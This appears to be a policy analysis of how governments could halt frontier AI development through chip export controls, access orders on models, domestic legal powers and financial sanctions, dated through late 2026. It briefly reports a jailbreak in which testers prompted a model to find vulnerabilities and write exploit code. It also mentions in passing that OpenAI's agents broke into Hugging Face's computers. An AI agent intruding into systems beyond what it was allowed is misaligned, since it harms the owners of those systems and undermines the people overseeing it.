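On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. It defined the chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which processed data about as fast as an H100 but had slower connections. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 BIS extended the restrictions to the H800 by replacing the connection speed criterion with performance density. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20 to stay within the new limits.

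In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* reports that the same package created two more foreign direct product rules and added 140 entries to the Entity List. If a treaty listed banned chips, sellers would have the same incentive as Nvidia to design products just under each new limit.

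The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further, requiring a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and sorting countries into three tiers (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). The top tier included the United States and 18 allies and partners, among them Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier.

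Most countries were in between, with a basic allowance of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. Companies could get more by qualifying as approved data-centre operators. Those from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single authorisation to build in most of the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

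The rule also introduced the first US export control on model weights, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. A new foreign direct product rule extended this control to weights that foreign companies had produced on chips subject to US export controls. A Brazilian company that trained such a model in São Paulo might have needed American permission to send the weights to another country.

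This rule came closer to an interlock than any other American export control so far. It rationed computing power worldwide and let buyers qualify for more by meeting conditions. But the conditions mainly concerned the security of chips and model weights. Developers did not have to show that their models were safe, and American developers could still train as much as they liked at home.

Nvidia called the AI Diffusion rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association objected in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) that the government had written the rule without formally consulting industry and with poor data. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally repealed it only in November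 2026, along with the control on weights. The caps and tiers never took effect, so they provide no evidence of how well rationing would have worked.

### The position in late 2026

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25 per cent fee (Pillsbury 2026). The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January by moving exports of the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

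The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, narrowly qualifies. Shipments of each product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers, and exports must not delay American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test every shipment. Chips from Taiwan therefore pass through the United States, where the government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff. The change does not apply to reexports, so BIS would still normally refuse to let a Malaysian company send the same H200 to China.

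By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, of the more than 3.4 million requested, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Many of these approvals may never have become sales. Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval to buy 150,000 of the chips. If those were all H200s in one cluster running at 40 per cent of their top speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 days.

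China then held up the trade. Trump said in May that Beijing "chose not to" approve purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. Some chips got through later. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. It also reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without explaining why. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that he expected no change in the policy, so the sales remain legal with a licence.

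A second rule is on hold for diplomatic reasons. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties together own at least half. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) gives the example of a company owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another. Before the rule, a listed company could often buy through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its own controls on rare-earth minerals. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027.

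Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had cleared three bills for the annual defence act, though neither chamber had yet passed the final text. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable.

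Under the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply US controls to the allies' companies anyway. The bill no longer bans servicing restricted machines already in China, but companies like ASML would need American permission to do so. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government would have a large commercial interest in the negotiations.

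### Their use in an interlock

These controls can take legal effect within a day, but they reduce computing power much more slowly. A ban on chips or memory limits new data centres within months, once buyers use up their stocks. A ban on lithography machines takes longer to have an effect because factories keep the machines they already have. To impose a halt after a sudden warning, governments would need to cut off chips and memory first. Controls on machines would matter more for maintaining a limit over several years.

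Even a complete chip ban would leave China's existing data centres running. Chen Jing, an analyst quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, estimates that Chinese companies could sustain their current operations for six to twelve months on the H20 and H200 chips they already have. He expects more difficulty when they need bigger clusters for the next generation of models. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in making the controls look ineffective, so the difficulty he predicts is more persuasive. His prediction suggests that controls could slow new frontier training while existing services continue, which is roughly the aim of a development halt.

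The most serious objection is that controls encourage the target to build its own industry. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman who voted for strict satellite controls in 1998, says foreign manufacturers responded to those controls by selling satellites without American parts. He sees the same happening with AI chips and cites Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

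The satellite comparison probably overstates how quickly Chinese companies can replace foreign technology. No company has yet found a replacement for ASML's EUV machines, and the number of chips is a poor measure of their total performance. Beijing also held back purchases of H200s when they were available, so selling China more chips would not necessarily stop its effort to replace them. But every year of controls gives Chinese companies a protected market, and an interlock that relied on today's bottlenecks would weaken as those companies caught up.

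An interlock would also need American policy to stay the same for longer than it has so far. Washington required a licence to export the H20 to China in April 2025, then said that summer that it would grant such licences. It dropped the AI Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it and moved to allow H200 exports within a year of that. The Dutch and Japanese controls on machines would survive another American reversal, but neither government can stop Nvidia from selling finished chips. A statutory ban, such as the one proposed in the AI Overwatch Act, would be harder for one president to undo. But that bill would ban certain exports only temporarily, and under its reported terms China could do nothing to end the ban early.

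Allied governments could also withhold supplies from the United States, as in Trager's proposed club. The Dutch licence requirement already covers ASML's exports to American factories. Withholding South Korean memory chips would have a faster effect, although Micron could replace some of them. The Netherlands and South Korea depend on American technology and military protection, so they would be very unlikely to try this without Washington's consent.

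The suspended ownership rule is a better model for lifting restrictions than any of the chip controls. BIS wrote the rule, suspended it in return for a specific concession from China, and set a date for it to resume. BIS could write a chip ban the same way and renew the suspension only while inspectors confirmed that a country was observing an agreed training limit. The Export Control Reform Act would probably allow this, but BIS could also renew the suspension without that confirmation unless Congress or a treaty prohibited it.

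## Stopping a model, and stopping a state's own developers

Export controls on chips can slow a country's growth in computing power, but they do nothing about a model that already exists. In June 2026 the US government applied export control law to two finished models from an American company, and within hours the company took them offline for all customers worldwide. This is probably the closest any government has come to switching off a frontier model.

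### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive work.

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, uses such letters to require a single company to get a licence for a stated transaction without publishing a rule. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the company needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The requirement covered deemed exports,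 so Anthropic could not let its foreign employees in California use the models without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

American users could lawfully have kept their access, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore suspended both models for everyone.

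Checking passports would not have solved the problem either, because many requests come from other companies' software, which sends prompts to the model through a programming interface (API). The National Law Review warned American businesses that a foreign contractor who used such software could be receiving a controlled export without logging in to Anthropic's service.

A second letter, on 26 June, removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could name its users.

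On 30 June Lutnick announced that BIS had reassessed the "diversion risks" and withdrawn the remaining controls, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### What Lutnick wrote and what others reported

In the first letter, Lutnick invoked the legal test for a control but apparently gave no facts to show that the models met it. That would reconcile two press accounts that seem to conflict. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story, reports that he cited the risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, while Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic complained the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026),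 that it had received no specific details.

Everything else about the motive comes from officials, the company or unnamed sources. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company had claimed to "jailbreak" Mythos, or get around its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made the model usable as a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, compares this account with Anthropic's, which is that a tester had found a narrow trick that exposed a few minor flaws.

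Anthropic later confirmed that the report came from researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors. They had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that all eight other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but its claim is specific enough for outsiders to check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

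There was also a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) cautions that this report rests on a single source and that Anthropic denies officials ever raised the matter.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body.

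The factual dispute reflects a disagreement about what should trigger a control. Hoefer distinguishes between testing whether a model lets an adversary do something that existing tools do not (an incremental-risk test) and testing only whether it has a dangerous ability (a capability test). Anthropic's defence works only under the incremental-risk test. The capability test is easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but nearly every frontier model would fail it. Anthropic made a similar point when it said that the government's standard would stop all new releases if it were applied to everyone. Some supporters of an interlock would welcome that result, but they would still need a rule that covered every developer, and Lutnick's letter covered only one.

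### Is using a model remotely an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows the government to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, including by telling a person that they need a licence. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. In a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether the department had followed this process.

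Kessler answered in July that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters do not need one. That is a reasonable account of how such letters usually work under the regulations, but it is a much weaker answer for section 4817, which covers only technologies that have come through the interagency process.

The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, needs no earlier identification. BIS can require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for that concern, but the law firm knows of no precedent for using the section against every foreigner. The department could reply that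 a Chinese agency can open an account in Canada, so an order limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. This reply justifies stricter checks on customers, but it hardly explains why a British engineer at Anthropic's offices had to stop work on the model.

Both provisions also require an export, and it is doubtful that there was one. When somebody in Toronto types a question, the provider sends back only the answer, and the model's weights stay on its servers. BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June.

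Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds further arguments against the government in the rules on deemed exports, which apply only when there is a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The rules also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

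Commerce's most promising answer is distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Some of the model's ability can then leave the country even if the weights do not. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code, which the rules allow. That comparison may be too generous to Anthropic, which has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way. Even so, a lawyer who asks for help with a contract is not distilling the model, and a limit on suspicious bulk use would address the danger more precisely.

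Rozenshtein suggests that particular answers might count as exports. The regulations control information needed to develop or use certain listed items, so instructions for a cyberattack could qualify. This looks like the government's strongest theory, but it covers only dangerous answers. To justify blocking all foreigners, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers, a point the two sides disputed. Lutnick also did not name any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone make.

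A control on the weights themselves would be much easier to defend in court, but it would not affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights. It would mostly affect foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that they could include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer power to regulate remote access to items already under its jurisdiction. The bill was still pending when Lutnick acted. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat it as a sign that existing law does not give BIS this power. Legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt, so the bill alone proves little, but together with the three opinions it makes the department's position look weak. Even if the bill became law, a court might still have to decide whether a model is an item under BIS's jurisdiction.

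### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a small San Jose company that makes drafting tools for lawyers, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* (NDTV) reports that the company asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek a temporary block. *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (MLex, 2026) reports its argument that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. Anthropic did not join the case.

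Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after the government lifted the order. *Legion LegalTech v. United States* therefore ended without a ruling on whether remote access is an export, and nothing in the case prevents Commerce from sending another such letter.

The next plaintiff will face the same timing problem if the government lifts its order before a judge can hear the case. The 2018 Act also exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff generally has to show that officials acted outside the statute altogether or violated the Constitution. Negotiating is quicker for a developer and avoids a fight with the office that decides on its licences.

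### What the order left running

Lutnick's letter concerned foreigners' access to two named models. Anthropic could have kept training their successor, and its American staff could have used Mythos 5 to help. Losing its foreign researchers would have slowed this work, perhaps considerably, but the letter did not target the work itself. The letter did not apply to OpenAI or Google, although Axios reports that the government had put an OpenAI model through reviews that the company called unsustainable. Even if Commerce had refused foreigners access to every frontier model, a laboratory with American staff and customers could have continued as before.

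The order also cut off friendly governments. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that the European Commission had only recently gained access to the models, which it considered useful for cyberdefence. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner told the newspaper that this made export control "very poorly suited" to the government's purpose. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further and argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate it better at home without stifling competition.

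As an interlock, the June order was effective at stopping the model but poorly defined how it could be turned back on. The first letter was to stay in force until another letter replaced it, and the House members had to ask which criteria would lead to its withdrawal. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, a condition outside Anthropic's control.

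The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also rejects harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. In a letter seen by Frenkel and Swanson, Lutnick then wrote that Anthropic had taken steps "to address the risks". Other developers cannot tell from this case what he would require of them.

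Developers still face the threat of another letter. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, but the order gave no power to stop a release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Mayer Brown suggests a more open method within existing law. BIS could publish the technical features that concern it and put models with those features in a temporary category on the control list, so that the same limit would apply to every developer.

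### American powers over training at home

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". He also wanted the government to be able to block the deployment of a model that failed. Stopping an American company from training a model in an American data centre needs a different power, and no existing federal statute clearly grants it.

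The president would need a statute to order a halt or close a data centre, even on national security grounds. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown* that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis for most American asset freezes, is poorly suited to stopping domestic research. It covers threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad, and it works by blocking transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest. The government could perhaps use a laboratory's foreign investors as the connection, but a court would probably reject this as a pretext if the real aim was to stop domestic research. IEEPA also protects trade in "informational materials", and Legion argued in its complaint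 that Fable and its answers were such materials. The United Nations Participation Act, which lets the president carry out Security Council sanctions, also deals mainly with economic relations and communications with foreign countries.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 does apply to domestic industry. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In theory, he could reserve so much of a company's computing power for government work that none remained for training. But Congress wrote the act to get things produced, and judges might not let him use it to keep chips idle. The act is more useful for gathering information. President Biden based the reporting rule in his 2023 executive order on it, though President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Inspectors could use such reports to locate the largest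 training runs, but the reports would not stop those runs.

Laboratories could agree to pause, but competitors that jointly hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises for national defence. A pause under such an agreement would need no new statute, but any company could refuse to join.

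The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is looser still. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. If a company falsely advertised that it followed the accord, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to sue it for deceiving customers, but that would not stop a training run. The accord could still be useful to an interlock if someone with legal authority received the auditors' findings, because auditors inside a laboratory would notice things that satellites and sales records don't show.

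A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would go further. As they presented it in March 2026, it would halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed national safeguards, and would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. A foreign government could therefore end the ban on its own country by passing such a law, which is a clearer way out than Lutnick gave Anthropic. But someone would have to judge whether the law was comparable, and passing a law does not prove that a country is enforcing it.

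The domestic half of the bill is less suited to a mutual halt because it would stop American construction whatever China did. It would also not restrict existing data centres, so one with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP every month.

Even a treaty would probably need a statute behind it. The Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a treaty does not automatically become law that American courts can enforce. Congress's 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention made it a crime for private persons to produce the weapons and set out how inspectors could get a warrant if a factory owner refused them entry. An AI halt would need similar provisions for data centres, as well as a training limit, an agency that could lower it, and a condition for lifting it. If the statute took effect only once the president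 certified that China had adopted and was observing the same limit, neither country would have to stop first.

### The free-speech objection

Developers would almost certainly challenge such a law under the First Amendment, and they would begin with the encryption cases of the 1990s. The US government then required a licence to export strong encryption software and treated posting the code on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued because he wanted to publish an encryption program he had written.

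In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled for him, holding that source code can be a form of expression and that making its author ask permission to publish was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in January 2000, before they could do so. That year, in *Junger v. Daley*, the appeals court in Ohio also held that source code is protected speech, but it sent the case back without striking down the controls. In 1996 a judge in Washington had upheld the restriction on Philip Karn's export of a disk of encryption code, although he could freely export a printed book containing the same code.

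Hoefer treats governments' power to control intangible code as settled since those suits. That fairly describes later practice, but the courts never gave a final answer. They agreed more on the principle that code can be speech than on how far governments can regulate it.

A limit on training computation has a good chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge. Programmers publish source code partly so that other people can read it, but nobody reads the billions of numbers in a model's weights. The limit would also apply regardless of the model's purpose or the views it expresses. When a law restricts conduct and affects speech only incidentally, American courts generally ask whether it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts no more speech than necessary. Preventing a catastrophe would meet the first requirement if the government could show that the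 danger was real. Exemptions for small models and research would make the second easier to meet.

An access ban like the June order is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it stops people from receiving information. The export regulations exempt published software partly for this reason. The exemption may not help a developer like Anthropic, which sells access to Fable 5 but has never published the model's weights. A research ban would be even harder to defend. Enforcing the MIRI draft's ban against a professor who wanted to publish a paper would closely resemble the licensing system that Bernstein challenged.

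Singling out one developer creates a separate risk. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation as a violation of the company's constitutional rights, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). A related case in the appeals court in Washington was still going on in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Neither case concerns export law, but a company that received a private letter while its rivals did not could make a similar argument. A published limit that applied to every developer would be much safer.

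### The European Union

The European Union has a clearer power to stop a release than the United States has. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. If necessary, it can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. It can fine a developer that does not comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

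Before requiring measures, the Commission can also open a dialogue with the developer and make binding any commitments the developer offers. Under European law, Anthropic's promises in June might have taken this form, with a published legal basis and court review of the Commission's decisions.

But the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission learns of some training runs early, but the notice gives it no power to forbid them. An American company could also leave the European market and keep training at home. Because of the exclusion, a European developer could train a model above the agreed limit as long as it did not release it. To join a halt on development, the EU would have to amend the act or pass a new law.

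### China

China's published rules have a similar gap. The generative AI measures in force since August 2023 do not apply to organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Where the measures do apply, regulators can order a service to suspend operations, and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before they open to the public.

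In practice Beijing has many other ways to stop a training run. National security law gives officials broad powers to review important technologies, and local governments control land and electricity for data centres. In 2026 the government also held up Chinese companies' purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington had approved. A laboratory in Hangzhou told to stop training would be very unlikely to fight the instruction in court.

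China could therefore probably stop its developers faster than the United States could, but the United States would have difficulty verifying that China had done so. Chinese officials could halt a training run with a private instruction and let it resume with another, leaving nothing for a foreign government to read. A mutual halt would require China to publish its limit as law and let inspectors into the data centres, even if it did not need such a law to control its own companies.

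## Financial sanctions and blacklists

A government cannot order a foreign laboratory to stop training, but it can bar its own banks and companies from dealing with that laboratory. On 19 October 2026 the US State Department imposed sanctions on Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, a small Chinese company whose software helps train AI models. Its founder, Ding Linwei, is a former Google engineer convicted in an American court of stealing Google's AI secrets. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, the department also penalised the Chinese investor MiraclePlus and three affiliates for giving Zhisuan its first funding, which MiraclePlus denies.

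These sanctions punished a theft. No government is known to have blacklisted a developer for training too powerful a model, but such a listing would work in much the same way.

### From the listing to the bank's refusal

Suppose the US government learns that a developer in Shenzhen is secretly training a model above an agreed limit. The developer owns half of a data-centre company in Singapore, which owns half of a server-leasing firm in Malaysia.

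The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) assembles the evidence and adds the developer to its list of Specially Designated Nationals, the main American financial blacklist. It gives no warning, because the developer could use the time to move its money. Americans may no longer deal with the developer without a licence, and they must freeze any of its property that they hold. The developer still owns that property, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president confiscate foreign property only during armed hostilities or after an attack.

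OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) extends the same restrictions to any company in which listed persons own 50 per cent or more, even if OFAC has not named it. The restrictions therefore apply to the Singapore company and the Malaysian firm, although the developer's indirect stake in the Malaysian firm is only a quarter. OFAC adds together the stakes of separate listed owners, as the suspended Entity List rule would. The developer could get below half by selling a few shares to a friend, but the law firm Davis Polk warns that OFAC looks for "sham transactions" that hide a continuing interest.

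A week later the Singapore company tries to pay $40 million to a Taiwanese server maker. Its bank sends the dollars through an account at a New York bank, as foreign banks usually do. The New York bank's screening software finds neither company on the list, but a compliance officer checks who owns the payer. Because of that ownership, the bank must freeze the $40 million rather than return it, and report it to OFAC within ten business days.

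The bank in Singapore would probably refuse the payment before it got that far. Under IEEPA, the civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, here $80 million, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, while American courts cannot hold a bank liable for complying in good faith. Banks therefore often refuse payments that might be legal.

If the United States blacklisted a developer, American cloud companies would have to close its accounts, even in the middle of a training run. American chipmakers could not sell it anything, and American insurers could not pay its claims. Without insurance, it might default on the loans for its data centres. British and European companies would not have to cut the developer off until their own governments acted, but many would do so anyway to protect their access to American banks.

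The effect on training would depend on how many of its chips the developer rents. If it uses 20,000 H100s and rents 15,000 of them from companies that cut it off, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about nineteen months instead of just under five. If it owns all 20,000 and buys its electricity in yuan, the run could finish on time, and the sanctions would mainly affect its next data centre.

Some blacklists do much less. The Entity List restricts goods and technology but does not freeze money. In December 2021 the Treasury banned Americans from buying shares in SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, days before its planned public offering. SenseTime excluded American investors and listed in Hong Kong later that month.

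### Legal powers in Washington, Brussels and London

To use IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The powers apply only to that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration. The president can also block property during an investigation, so OFAC could freeze a suspected developer's assets before it finishes gathering evidence. If the developer sues, the government can show classified material to the judge in private. That protects intelligence sources, but the developer has to answer evidence it has not seen.

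President Biden declared an emergency in 2023 over Chinese progress in sensitive technologies, including AI. The resulting Treasury rule, which took effect in January 2025, barred American investment in Chinese developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule issued under IEEPA can therefore use a computation threshold. But Biden was concerned about Chinese military and intelligence capability, so a president worried about AI escaping human control should probably declare a separate emergency.

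The European Union needs two decisions to impose sanctions. Under Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union, the member governments agree on the sanctions as a matter of foreign policy. This requires unanimity, although a government can abstain. Under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, they then adopt, by qualified majority, a regulation that directly binds banks and companies throughout the EU.

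The main obstacle to an EU listing is that all 27 governments must agree. The sanctions on Russia expire every six months unless every government renews them, and Hungary and Slovakia have won concessions by threatening a veto. If an AI listing had a similar expiry date, any one government could end it by refusing to renew it. The developer could also challenge the evidence in court, as Yassin Kadi did.

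Britain can act faster. Under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, a minister can make sanctions regulations for reasons such as national security or foreign policy. The regulations can take effect immediately but lapse unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within 28 days. To list a person, the minister needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the person meets the regulations' criteria. Since 2022, an urgent procedure has let ministers copy an American, EU, Canadian or Australian listing for 56 days, renewable once, while they prepare their own case. This procedure could help spread a listing quickly through an interlock.

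British law allows ministers to sanction British targets as well as foreign ones. In 2022 they listed Graham Phillips, a British blogger in Russian-occupied Ukraine, and the High Court upheld the decision in 2024. In principle, ministers could therefore freeze the funds of a British laboratory, though stopping it from paying wages and rent would be a crude way to halt one training run. The British ownership rule differs from OFAC's in requiring a stake of more than 50 per cent and in covering companies that a listed person controls in other ways.

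### Whether cyber sanctions would be enough

The United States, the EU and Britain all have sanctions for cyberattacks. AP's *Treasury levels sanctions tied to a massive hack of telecom companies* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a Shanghai hacker, Yin Kecheng, over a breach of the department's own network, and a Sichuan company over the hacking of American telephone networks. Officials alleged that both were involved in actual intrusions.

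These powers might cover an AI developer whose agents carry out a cyberattack. If a Chinese company's agents broke into American computers as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, OFAC could argue that the company was at least indirectly responsible. The company would reply that nobody had told the agents to do it. In June 2025 President Trump limited the American cyber order to foreign persons, so it would not apply to OpenAI.

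Existing cyber sanctions would probably not cover training a dangerous model inside a data centre, because it is not an intrusion. The sanctions that the US has threatened for copying AI models would not cover a company that built an equally dangerous model from its own ideas. In July 2026, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot attributes the model's performance to its own changes to the architecture, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*. Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that for large-scale copying "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", as Güldoğan (2026) reports in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*.

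An interlock would therefore need new listing criteria, which could cover anyone who trains a model above the limit without approval, knowingly finances or supplies such a run, or refuses to admit inspectors. The criteria would also need to specify what evidence of compliance would end a listing. At present a listed company can ask for removal, but no fixed test guarantees it. MiraclePlus says it hopes to resolve its case through "candid communication".

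### IEEPA after the tariff ruling

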